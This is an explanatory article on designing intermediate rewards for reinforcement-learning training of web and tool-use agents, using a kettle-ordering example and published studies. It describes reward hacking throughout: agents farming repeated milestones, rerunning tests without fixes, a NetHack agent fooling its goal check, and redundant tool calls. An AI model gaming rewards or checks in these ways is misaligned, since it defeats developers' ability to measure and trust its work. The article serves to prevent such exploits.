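# One-time milestone credit and repeated-state penalties in training web and tool-use agents

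## How step-by-step rewards can pay an agent for repeating itself

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser on a person's behalf. A tool-use agent calls software functions, such as a mail search, a spreadsheet editor or a command line. Developers often train both with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. On a long task, a score based only on the final result gives the model little to learn from, so developers often reward intermediate results too, such as reaching the right page or putting the right item in the cart. But if the model is rewarded every time it produces the same intermediate result, it can collect more reward by repeating that result than by continuing the task. One-time milestone credit and repeated-state penalties are training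 rules meant to prevent this, with a limit on the number of actions as a backup.

### What happens in an episode

At each step, a web agent receives an observation of the page and responds with one action, a short command such as clicking element 42, scrolling down or typing a phrase. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) describes an observation as a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the buttons, links and fields on the page. The browser carries out the action, which may or may not change the page, and the agent receives the next observation. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first observation until the agent stops or the training program stops it. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards.

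A tool-use agent works the same way, with function calls in place of clicks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) traces an office assistant asked to summarise last week's emails about a project and add a slide to the team's presentation. The assistant searches the mailbox and gets back the first ten of 47 matching messages. It opens five threads, works out what the team decided, looks at the last slide in the file and adds a new one after it. The search result left out 37 messages, and web pages don't show everything either, so an agent never sees the whole situation and sometimes has good reason to look at the same thing twice.

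Episodes vary a lot in length. Kim and colleagues collected web tasks with human demonstrations and found a median of about 5 steps for easy tasks, 9 for medium and 20 for hard, with some running past 40.

### How a reward becomes an update

A language model samples its output, so its attempts at the same task differ. Reinforcement learning depends on that variation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model produces responses, a reward function scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable. In this role, the model is called the policy, meaning the rule that picks the next action.

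A score of 1.0 is more impressive on a task the agent nearly always fails than on one it nearly always completes. Training methods therefore use the advantage instead of the raw reward. The advantage is how much better or worse an action or trajectory did than some baseline, and it sets the direction and strength of the update.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the method, samples a group of answers to one question, scores them all and computes for each answer *i*

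A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in answer *i* then gets the same advantage A_i. The update makes those tokens more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative. Two further terms in the formula keep each update small and the model close to its starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how one attempt compares with the others at the same task, which is why GRPO needs many attempts per task. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Roitman's training plan for the office assistant uses eight.

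For agents, Roitman gives a version in which R_i is the sum of all rewards in the episode, and the update covers only the text the agent wrote, not the pages and tool results it read. *DeepSeekMath* also has a variant that scores every step separately and credits each token with the normalised rewards of the steps that follow. The whole-episode version is simpler, but it does not distinguish useful steps from wasted ones within an attempt. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model trained for scientific and agent work, warns that credit based on the outcome alone can reinforce repeated tool calls when the session eventually succeeds.

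### Why designers pay for milestones

An outcome reward depends only on whether the agent completed the task. It is easy to define and often easy to check, but it provides little training signal when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts and trains on groups of eight. About 85% of the groups (0.98^8) will contain no success. Every attempt in such a group scores zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

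Clay and colleagues show the effect on a deliberately small problem, in which a model earned a reward only if its output contained a particular film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. They report that training with a dense and correct reward, which gave partial credit for getting closer, could teach behaviour that the original model almost never produced. This result depends on the reward being correct, which is harder to ensure in a web shop because progress there is harder to measure than distance from a fixed sentence.

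Agents face the same difficulty over longer tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) says that outcome signals are often too sparse for searches with many steps, and gives this as the reason for using process rewards, which reward individual steps. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) add in *Lean4AgenticRL* that an outcome reward does not distinguish useful actions from redundant ones in a successful trajectory.

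A milestone reward is a process reward given when the agent reaches a checkable intermediate result, such as "the item is in the cart". Kim and colleagues trained a model that writes a checklist of these milestones for each task, typically with three to five entries, and then scores every step against it.

Subgoal rewards can help an agent complete more tasks if they are kept small relative to the main reward. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) varied the weight of the subgoal reward for a web agent. The agent completed 30.9% to 32.1% of its tasks with weights between 0 and 0.1, and 36.4% with a weight of 0.3, a modest gain of four or five percentage points. With large weights, it overfitted to subgoal progress at the expense of finishing tasks.

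### Stuck loops and milestone farming

A loop is one or more repeated steps that bring no new information and change nothing. Two different faults produce loops, and they can look alike in a log of the agent's actions.

In one kind of repetition, the agent is stuck. Kim and colleagues mention web agents that enter the same query over and over after a minor problem and eventually fail the task. The agent gets no reward for repeating itself. It either can't find a useful next action or has failed to detect that its last action had no effect, so it continues until the episode ends. Training discourages such a loop as long as other attempts in the group do better, because the stuck attempt then gets a negative advantage. This correction disappears when every attempt gets stuck at the same point. Training can even reinforce the loop when an agent repeats itself for a while and then succeeds, since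 the whole-episode advantage rewards the repeated steps along with the rest.

The other fault is milestone farming, in which an agent reaches the same milestone repeatedly to collect its reward each time. The agent repeats itself because this earns reward, not because it is stuck, and each training update strengthens the habit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the classic case of a boat-racing game that rewarded an agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled in a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

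Farming is a form of reward hacking, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* as maximising a proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. The designer of a milestone reward wants the agent to buy the kettle, but the program counts events that usually happen on the way to buying one.

The risk also applies to command-line agents. *Lean4AgenticRL* describes a reward that checks, partly by using another language model as a judge, whether a coding agent repeatedly tried to fix and retest its work. An agent could satisfy the check by running the same test command several times without fixing anything in between. This is a warning about what an agent may learn, with no measurement of how often one does.

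### Ordering a kettle

Suppose an agent must order a kettle from a web shop within 30 steps. It earns a reward of 0.1 each time it reaches any of four milestones: bringing up search results, opening a product page, adding an item to the cart, and filling in the checkout form. Placing the order earns 1.0 and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is their sum.

The direct route takes 8 steps. The agent has the kettle in the cart at step 6, fills in the checkout form at step 7 and places the order at step 8. The return is 4 × 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.4.

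Now suppose the agent removes the kettle from the cart. The shop returns to the exact state it was in after step 5, and adding the kettle again triggers "item in cart" a second time. Each cycle of removing and adding takes two steps and earns 0.1. After step 6, the agent has collected 0.3 and has 24 steps left, enough for 12 cycles. If it repeats the cycle until the step limit, it earns 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 without buying the kettle, which is more than the agent that bought it earned.

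The agent can get an even higher return by stopping the cycle in time to place the order. After 11 cycles, it is at step 28 with a total reward of 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4. Filling in the form at step 29 adds 0.1, and placing the order at step 30 adds 1.0, for a return of 2.5.

A GRPO group could contain the three attempts above and a fourth in which the agent opened the product page, then clicked a greyed-out button until the limit, earning 0.2. The last two columns show the advantage GRPO would assign to each attempt, first with the milestone rewards and then with a plain outcome reward of 1 for a completed order and 0 otherwise.

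| Attempt | Steps | Kettle ordered | Return | Advantage, with milestones | Advantage, outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 8 | yes | 1.4 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Farm until the limit | 30 | no | 1.5 | +0.12 | −1.00 |
| Farm for 11 cycles, then order | 30 | yes | 2.5 | +1.35 | +1.00 |
| Stuck on the product page | 30 | no | 0.2 | −1.47 | −1.00 |

Training does not reinforce the direct route at all, but it slightly reinforces an attempt that never ordered anything. The exact zero is specific to this group, but the direct route ranks below both farming attempts in any group that contains them. The outcome reward avoids this problem, though it treats the 8-step and 30-step purchases as equally good, the weakness *Intern-S2-Preview* describes.

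The agent can learn this behavior without planning it. In an early episode, it might happen to take the kettle out of the cart and put it back. That attempt scores 0.1 more than an otherwise identical one, so the update makes the detour slightly more likely. After enough updates, the agent can end up taking the detour routinely.

The agent could also loop by going back to the results page and opening the product again, which would trigger two milestones in two steps. Whichever loop it uses, the best policy still orders the kettle at the end, because the last two steps of the episode earn 1.1 at the checkout and at most 0.2 in a loop. An agent that has learned this policy perfectly therefore completes the task every time. Its success rate is 100%, the same as that of an agent that takes the direct route, so a developer who watches only the success rate has no reason to suspect that most of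 the steps are unnecessary.

### A recipe from the literature

The rule in the example, which unintentionally rewards an agent for emptying and refilling a cart, is close to published advice. Roitman's book includes a model answer on designing rewards for a browsing agent, using a flight search as the task. It calls a reward of 1 for the right final state and 0 otherwise "simple but hard to learn from", and it recommends a denser alternative for training. That version gives 0.3 for reaching an intermediate goal such as the flight search page and 0.1 for each page that brings the agent closer to the target. It deducts 0.01 per action and 0.05 for an action that produces an error.

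The answer lists reward hacking among the challenges but doesn't say that each intermediate goal is rewarded only once, though a careful reader might assume it. Without that rule, applying the recipe to the kettle makes farming far more attractive than it is in the example. Each remove-and-add cycle earns 0.3 and loses 0.02 to action penalties, for a net gain of 0.28. With 1.0 for the order, and ignoring the bonus for getting closer, the direct route returns 2.12, farming until the limit returns 4.20, and farming for 11 cycles before ordering returns 5.20. The action penalty was supposed to encourage short trajectories, but at this size it has little effect.

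Roitman's plan for the office assistant is better protected against repetition. It gives a reward of 0.05 for each successful call to an application, but deducts 0.10 for repeating an identical action and ends the episode after 50 steps. Still, 50 successful calls, each slightly different, would add up to 2.5, while the accompanying sandbox code gives only 1.0 for completing a task.

That plan contains two of the three defences, a repeat penalty and a step cap. A repeat penalty is any training rule that makes a repeated step less likely, either by giving it a negative reward or by reducing its credit. It can act on both stuck loops and farming. A step cap is the maximum number of actions allowed in an episode, which limits the losses or rewards that either kind of loop can accumulate. Both of Roitman's recipes lack the third defence, one-time credit, which rewards a milestone only the first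 time the agent reaches it in an episode. The training program enforces this with a ledger, a record of the milestones already rewarded that starts empty in each episode.

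## Choosing milestones and paying each one once

One-time credit takes little code. Most of the work is deciding what counts as a milestone and how much reward to give for it. For each milestone, the designer writes a test and assigns a key, a unique label used as the milestone's entry in the ledger.

### Writing the test

A milestone test should check the state of the site or tool, not the agent's account of it. For the milestone "the kettle is in the cart", the program can check the shop's database for one unit of the right product in the agent's cart. If it searches the agent's messages for "added to cart" instead, the agent can earn the reward just by writing those words.

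Training environments often expose the information needed to detect milestones. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses a test that compares the state before and after an action and returns 1 if the change completes a subgoal. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the test detects that the agent has picked up or heated an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it detects that the agent has moved to a page nearer the target product. The test doesn't need a learned model or human labels in either environment.

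In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) count a phone app milestone such as "Search button clicked" as reached when its text and a description of the agent's action are more similar than a set threshold. This works without access to an app's internal data, but a click that had no effect can still match.

Some tasks produce a document and leave no database entry to check. *Reward Engine* (2026) recommends recomputing each check from the finished file, the log of actions and the environment, and keeping a receipt such as "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". The receipt lets a developer distinguish between a requirement the agent missed and a file the checker couldn't open.

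A designer can write the milestones by hand or extract them from successful attempts. Zheng and colleagues have a language model read a successful attempt and list its checkpoints. *MileGPO* (2026) compares success rates, selecting an intermediate state if the attempts that reached it succeeded more often than the whole group of attempts at that task. Both methods need at least one success. If the agent never completes the task, which is when milestones would help most, a designer has to write them by hand.

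### Giving each milestone a key

Some milestones involve a count, such as opening three different product pages to compare kettles. A single key for "product page opened" would limit credit to the first page, while using no key would let the agent get credit for opening the same page three times. The designer can instead build each key from the milestone's name and the product's ID number, and give a third of the reward for each of the first three new keys.

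The product number should come from the shop's records, because one product can have several web addresses. The limit of three rewards is also essential. Without it, a shop with 10,000 products would offer 10,000 rewards, and an agent that can create drafts or folders could earn rewards indefinitely by creating new ones, each with its own key.

A key can also record what changed between two uses of a tool. Wang and colleagues warn about empty test reruns in *Lean4AgenticRL*. The designer can prevent these from earning repeated credit by including a fingerprint of the code in the key, so that a second run on unchanged code produces no new key. The agent could still add a blank line before each run to get a new key, so this milestone needs a limit too.

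### Keeping the ledger

Let b_k be the reward for milestone k. After each action t, the program runs the tests and pays

m_t = the sum of b_k over every k whose test passes and whose key is not in the ledger

It then adds those keys to the ledger. At the start of the episode, it should also run every test once and record any milestone that already holds, so that the agent gets no credit for a kettle that was already in the cart.

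Keys stay in the ledger until the episode ends, so each b_k enters the total at most once. For an episode of T steps and K milestones,

m_1 + m_2 + … + m_T ≤ b_1 + b_2 + … + b_K = B

B is the milestone budget. The bound holds for any episode length and any agent behavior. A counted milestone contributes one term for each key the designer allows, so the number of keys needs a limit.

The problem that the ledger addresses also occurs outside web agents. Clay and colleagues write that language models trained on partial credit often try to collect more of it by repeating early reasoning steps known to earn it. For a calculus problem, they deducted 0.3 when the model went in circles without reaching the answer. A ledger would instead give no extra credit for the repeated steps.

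Recent papers use different methods to reward a milestone only the first time it is completed. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, train a model to edit images with tools and give it a "one-time bonus" when it first uses a required rotation or flip correctly. Zheng and colleagues keep a pointer to the next unmet milestone and only move it forward. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, reward a checklist item when a language-model judge changes its verdict from unsatisfied to satisfied, and they assume that this happens only once. None of these papers reports an experiment that removes only the once-per-episode condition, so the argument for it is mainly arithmetic.

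### Sizing the budget

Let R be the reward for completing the task, with 0 for failing. If B is smaller than R, every successful attempt earns more than every failed one, because a success earns at least R and a failure earns at most B.

The kettle example meets this condition, with a budget of 0.4 against an outcome reward of 1.0. Roitman's recipe, at 0.3 per intermediate goal, would give the same four milestones a budget of 1.2. If the shop had a "Buy again" button, an agent could use it to order the kettle without triggering any milestone and would earn 1.0. An agent that filled in the checkout form and stopped there would earn 1.2, ignoring the small action penalties for both agents.

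Even when the milestone budget B is below R, a strategy that succeeds less often can have a higher average return. A strategy's average return is its success rate times R, plus its average milestone reward. The average milestone reward can differ by at most B between two strategies, so it can outweigh a difference in success rate of up to B/R, which is 40 percentage points with the kettle's rewards. The effect is that large only when one strategy collects every milestone and the other collects none, but the risk is a reason to keep the budget well below R.

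*Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to recover from faults, gives a failed attempt 0.3 times the share of required actions it matched, and a completed task up to 1.0. Without partial credit, all attempts earned the same reward on 38% of its training tasks. The web-agent experiments in *A Subgoal-driven Framework* also had a good result with a weight of 0.3. However, other reward terms can remove the gap between failed and completed attempts. *Bench2Robust* reduces the reward for slow completions, so one that takes 47 steps or more earns only 0.3, the same as a failed attempt that matched every required action.

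Under GRPO, even very small milestone rewards can guide an agent that never succeeds, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four attempts all fail but earn milestone rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and would be the same if every reward were a hundred times smaller. Once some attempts succeed, the outcome reward dominates. In variants of GRPO that omit the division, smaller milestone rewards give a weaker signal.

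### The kettle with one-time credit

With a ledger, the agent earns credit only the first time it puts the kettle in the cart. The four attempts from the earlier example now score as follows.

| Attempt | Steps | Return, paid every time | Return, paid once | Advantage, paid once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | +1.00 |
| Farm until the limit | 30 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.91 |
| Farm for 11 cycles, then order | 30 | 2.5 | 1.4 | +1.00 |
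| Stuck on the product page | 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.08 |

Training now favours the direct route and discourages farming until the limit. But an agent that empties and refills its cart 11 times before ordering earns as much as one that takes the direct route, because one-time credit removes the gain from looping without penalizing it. GRPO credits the attempt as a whole, so the update also reinforces the 22 wasted steps. If the developer adds the ledger after the agent has learned to farm, these rewards give the agent no reason to take the shorter of two successful routes.

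Training can collapse when extra steps carry no penalty, as an experiment in *ASTRA* (2026) illustrates. Each task had n required sub-tasks, and in one version the reward was the share that the agent solved. This reward has a fixed maximum, as total credit for one-time milestones does. The agent made more and more tool calls, and its attempts lengthened until training collapsed. A plausible reason is that an extra call could raise the reward by solving another sub-task but could never lower it.

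Rewarding only the number of sub-tasks solved per call had the opposite effect, and the number of turns fell sharply. *ASTRA* combined the two measures in a score of about 2s / (n + c), where s is the number of sub-tasks solved, n the total number of sub-tasks and c the number of calls. An agent that solves all four sub-tasks scores 1 if it makes four calls and 0.5 if it makes 12. Repeat penalties, covered later, apply to the repeated steps themselves.

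### Milestones that the agent undoes

The ledger records that the agent reached a milestone, not whether the milestone still holds. An agent that puts the kettle in the cart, takes it out and gives up keeps its 0.1 credit, so it scores the same as an agent that left the kettle in the cart and was closer to finishing.

Rechecking every milestone at the end would not solve this, because placing an order empties the cart, and every successful agent has left the search results page by then. The designer could make credit for page visits permanent and, in failed attempts, give credit for items in the cart only if they are still there at the end. Alternatively, the program could take back the reward when the agent undoes the milestone, which leads to the progress-difference rewards in the next section.

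Zhang and colleagues' formula can reward the same checklist item twice. It compares the item's status before and after a step but keeps no record of earlier rewards, so an agent that undid an item and satisfied it again would earn the reward again. This could also happen without the agent undoing anything, if an inconsistent judge passed an item, failed it at the next step and then passed it again. The weights in each checklist sum to 1, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the total reward cannot exceed 1 because each item "only flips once", but the formula does not enforce this. Keeping a record of rewarded items would prevent the second reward in both cases.

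### Tests that pass when they shouldn't

An agent can still learn to produce a false pass that is rewarded only once per episode, because it can collect that reward in every episode. Training will favour the false pass if it takes less work than reaching the real milestone.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained to play the dungeon game NetHack, using a reward model built from a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The agent surprised the researchers by reaching a 40% success rate on a task that should have taken it into the lower levels. It had stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called the yellow mold, which it used as a drug to hallucinate that it had reached the goal. A ledger of credited milestones would help little here, because the agent needs to fool the goal test only once per episode.

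One-time credit can also make random errors worse. Suppose a language-model judge checks the trajectory after every step and has an independent 2% chance each time of wrongly passing an unmet milestone. The chance of at least one false pass is about 15% over 8 steps and about 45% over 30, and the ledger makes the resulting credit permanent. Longer attempts therefore tend to earn more undeserved credit. The program can reduce this effect by calling the judge only when something relevant has changed, or by requiring a second judgement before it gives credit.

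How the reward is distributed across steps also affects the speed and stability of training. Zhang and colleagues used a judge at every step and compared three ways of assigning the resulting credit. Credit for individual steps produced the fastest early improvement but also the earliest and most severe collapse. They attribute this collapse to judge noise. Credit for the whole trajectory produced slower early improvement but more stable training.

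*Reward Engine* proposes testing each check on labelled counterexamples before training, because a check may read the wrong column or accept a nearly correct result. For the kettle task, the counterexamples could include a cart with the wrong model, a cart with two kettles, and a kettle saved to a wish list. A repaired check should still give the right answer on every case it handled correctly before. Wang and colleagues add programmed checks for suspicious behaviour such as consecutive repetition. These checks can only subtract reward, so the agent gains nothing by triggering them.

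### Valid routes that miss a milestone

A milestone list can penalise an agent for completing the task in a different way. Suppose all four attempts in a group buy the kettle. Three use the cart and earn 1.4, while the fourth clicks "Buy now" on the product page, skips the cart and earns 1.3. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73, so training strongly discourages a valid purchase. Reducing the milestone rewards to 0.001 would not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would leave the advantages the same.

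*MUA-RL* (2025) avoids the problem with a pure outcome reward, which accepts any sequence of tool calls that leads to the right result. It argues that more complicated rewards may discourage the agent from trial and error. But a pure outcome reward brings back the sparse signal that milestones were meant to fix. *Bench2Robust* offers a useful compromise by giving partial credit only to failed attempts, so an agent that completes the task by an unexpected route loses nothing for skipping a required action. Designers can also write alternatives into the test, for example by accepting a kettle either in the cart or on the checkout page.

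Zheng and colleagues instead update their milestones when the agent finds a better route, such as using a search bar where it used to scroll. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, their larger model completed 44.0% of tasks with updated milestones and 41.4% with fixed ones written by people. On a second benchmark, the fixed milestones did better, 63.0% against 61.1%. Both kinds beat a plain outcome reward, which reached 39.7% on AndroidWorld and 51.1% on the second benchmark. These results are good evidence that milestones help, but the evidence for updating them is rather weak.

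The pointer accepts only the next milestone on the list, so an agent that completes the third milestone before the second gets no credit for the third. Once the agent completes the second, the pointer moves to the third, and the agent has to repeat an action it has already taken to unlock any later reward. A ledger without a fixed order avoids this problem. Where the order matters, the designer can put the requirement in the test.

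### A ledger the agent cannot see

The training program keeps the ledger of credited milestones, and the agent usually can't see it. Zheng and colleagues' agent receives the instruction, the current screenshot and its action history, but not the pointer. The screen can therefore look the same in two situations, with an empty cart and the kettle for sale, even though adding the kettle earns 0.1 in one and nothing in the other.

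An agent with its full history can often tell which case it is in. But long-running agents may use context compression, in which a program replaces older steps with a short summary to fit the model's text limit. If the summary leaves out the first time the kettle was in the cart, the agent can't tell the two cases apart.

Under GRPO, the main effect is noise, because the same action after the same text sometimes raises the return and sometimes does not. The problem is more serious for methods that train a critic, a second model that predicts future reward from what the agent has seen, because without the ledger in its input the critic cannot predict whether the next milestone reward will arrive.

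The simplest remedy is to give the ledger to the critic, which exists only during training. Showing it to the agent would also resolve the ambiguity, but the agent might learn to depend on a list that it won't have in real use. A safer option is to keep a list of completed milestones in the compressed summary, both during and after training, since the agent needs a record of what it has done anyway.

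### Caps, split budgets and gates

Some training rules limit intermediate rewards without a full ledger. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, use a capped bonus in a method called SPEAR. They found that a model with access to a code interpreter stopped writing code after too many error messages, so they rewarded it for using the tool:

tool bonus = min(1, 0.1 × number of valid tool calls)

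The outcome reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, so a failure with the full bonus still scores lower than any success. But the formula rewards the first ten valid calls even if they are useless or repeated. When the researchers kept a tool-call reward at full strength throughout training, the model made so many calls that it ran out of room to submit an answer, and its accuracy fell. SPEAR therefore reduces the bonus to zero over the first 200 training steps.

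Adding this fading bonus had mixed results. With GRPO on ALFWorld, it raised a small model's success rate from 77.3% to 88.9% but lowered a larger model's from 90.6% to 85.2%. The 90.6% may be a mistake, because all seven ALFWorld figures in its row also appear in a row for the smaller model with a different algorithm. On WebShop, the bonus added 3.3 points for the small model and 1.2 for the larger one. These comparisons test the fading bonus as a whole and do not isolate the effect of the cap.

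Guo and colleagues use a fixed budget. If an image task requires N tools, each can earn at most 1/N:

reward for a rotation or flip = 1/N on its first correct use, then 0

Crops can be more or less accurate, so the model earns credit only for improving on its best crop so far. If successive crops overlap the target region by 40%, 30% and 70%, the model earns credit for 40%, nothing, and then another 30%. The total depends only on the best crop, so repeating a crop earns nothing, but the model can still earn credit for tiny improvements long after it has the answer.

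The budget adds up to 1, the same as the reward for a correct answer. The model also found a way to exploit the one-time bonus. When an image needed rotating, it could try 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn to make sure it used the required tool. In one case, it rotated the image correctly but kept calling other rotation tools and failed the task. A ledger can't prevent this, because each rotation is a different action. The researchers added penalties for using more than one turn beyond the number of required tools, and for other wasteful or poorly grounded tool use.

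The experiments show that the rewards and penalties depend on each other. On a benchmark requiring several tools, the full method scored 60.1, against 50.7 without the tool rewards and 55.9 without the penalties. On V*, a test of finding small details in images, it scored 83.7, against 78.5 without the tool rewards and 71.2 without the penalties. Keeping the tool rewards but removing the penalties was therefore worse on V* than removing the tool rewards, and worse than the original model, which scored 74.6.

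A gated bonus pays for intermediate steps only if the final result is correct. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, use one to train a model that searches for evidence and then judges which of two answers is better:

reward = outcome + λ × tool reward, if the judgement is correct; otherwise 0

Without a tool reward, the model avoided searching and became less accurate. With an ungated reward, it searched too much, probably because it could earn credit for choosing the right tools even when its judgement was wrong. Changing λ, the weight of the tool reward, from 0.5 to 1 made no statistically significant difference.

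However, a gate does not ensure that the rewarded steps are useful. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) used questions about images to test a reward for correct answers with a conditional bonus for successful tool use. The share of attempts that used a tool rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy increased only modestly.

The gate also depends on the agent succeeding fairly often. Hu and colleagues' model chooses between two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time, and only about 3% of groups of five guesses would contain no correct answer. The web agent in the earlier example succeeds in only 2% of its attempts, so a gated milestone reward would be zero for every attempt in most groups, which are the groups milestones were supposed to help.

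## Paying for the change in progress instead of the milestone event

With a ledger, an agent keeps its milestone reward even if it later undoes the milestone. The main alternative is to give every state a progress score and reward the agent for the change in score at each step. If putting the kettle in the cart raises the score from 0.2 to 0.3, the agent earns 0.1. It loses 0.1 if it takes the kettle out again, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle.

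Paying for the change in progress addresses an old problem, which Randløv and Alstrøm met when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper of the same name). *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced several well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that were not differences in a score. Its remedy is potential-based shaping, which rewards the change in a progress score called the "potential".

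### Why the rewards cancel

Many training methods discount later rewards, so that a reward received t steps from now counts for γ^t of its value, with γ slightly below 1. Let Φ(s) be the progress score of state s. Potential-based shaping adds this reward when the agent moves from state s_t to state s_{t+1}:

F_t = γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

Over two steps, the discounted total is

F_0 + γF_1 = [γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] = γ²Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_0)

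The score of the middle state cancels, because the second step subtracts exactly what the first step added. The same thing happens at every later step, so after T steps the total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The total extra reward depends only on the scores of the first and last states. If the last state always has a score of zero, every attempt from the same starting state gets the same extra reward, −Φ(s_0), so the extra reward can't change which policy is best. This holds even if the scores are badly wrong, although bad scores can slow learning.

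Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward, except a rescaling of the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still find another kind that is safe there.

### A loop between 0.3 and 0.4

Suppose an agent moves from a state with a score of 0.3 to one with a score of 0.4 and back again, and γ is 0.99. A developer might leave out the discount and pay the plain difference Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t). The two versions give different totals for the loop:

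- Plain difference: (0.4 − 0.3) + 0.99 × (0.3 − 0.4) = 0.1 − 0.099 = **+0.001**
- Discount inside: (0.99 × 0.4 − 0.3) + 0.99 × (0.99 × 0.3 − 0.4) = 0.096 − 0.102 = **−0.006**

With the plain difference, each cycle still gives the agent a small net reward because the gain comes one step before the loss. Later cycles count for less, so even an endless loop adds up to only about 0.05, while an agent that moves up to 0.4 and stays there receives 0.1. In general, the total reward from the plain difference can never exceed the highest possible score minus the starting score.

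The loss of 0.006 is not a penalty for looping, because the agent's total is the same with or without the loop. If the episode ends with a score of zero, an agent that starts at 0.3 receives a total of −0.3 from there on. If it goes round the loop first, it receives −0.006 in the loop and then −0.3 discounted by two steps, which is −0.294, so the total is still −0.3. Only the delay to the outcome reward discourages the loop. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the related point that some steps inside a loop can earn a positive reward even though no policy can raise its total by looping.

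Without discounting, γ is 1 and the two versions are identical. The loop then adds exactly zero, as in the version of GRPO that sums all the rewards in an episode.

### The score at the end of the episode

The guarantee holds only if the final state has a score of zero, but a web agent can run out of steps in any state. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that in an episode of fixed length H, shaping adds γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0) to the return, where Φ is the score. The first term depends on where the agent stopped, so an agent that gives up with the kettle in its cart keeps the reward for getting that far.

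The developer can prevent this by setting the score to zero whenever an episode ends, including when the step cap ends it. The last step then cancels all the progress reward given so far. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when only the goal carries a reward, this gives every attempt that misses the goal the same return. Its method leaves final scores above zero, which gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

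The kettle task shows both choices. Suppose the score is 0.1 on the results page, 0.2 on the product page, 0.3 with the kettle in the cart, and 0.4 once the agent has filled in the checkout form or placed the order. Rewards are not discounted.

| Attempt | Ledger | Difference, final score kept | Difference, final score set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Farm for 11 cycles, then order | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
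| Farm until the limit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fill the cart, empty it and give up | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stuck on the product page | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The returns in the last column are the same as those of a plain outcome reward. So for GRPO with one advantage per episode, potential-based shaping with a zero final score changes neither the best policy, as the theory guarantees, nor the training signal.

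Shaping can still help methods that use a critic to predict future reward, because the agent can learn from a good step before it has ever finished a task. Bahrpeyma explains that for simple learners that keep a table of values, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to filling the table with the progress scores before training. With GRPO, a developer who wants partial progress to count has to keep the final progress score above zero. The highest progress score should stay well below the reward for completing the task, for the same reason that a ledger's budget should.

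### Scores that depend on the history

Changes in the score cancel around a loop only if the score returns to its old value when the agent returns to its old state. This is easy to arrange when a program calculates the score from the shop's database. An empty cart then gets the same score however many times the agent has emptied it.

Some tasks need a record of the past. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent on a grid must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Its position alone doesn't reveal how many flags it has, so the researchers included the flags in the state. They set the score to

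Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The score rises towards zero as the agent collects flags, and going back over old ground doesn't change n.

A learned score is less predictable. Suppose a language model estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, using the current page and all previous actions. When the agent returns to an earlier page, the list of actions is longer, so the score may be different. As the agent alternates between two pages, the model might give scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.42, and the agent would gain 0.02 per cycle.

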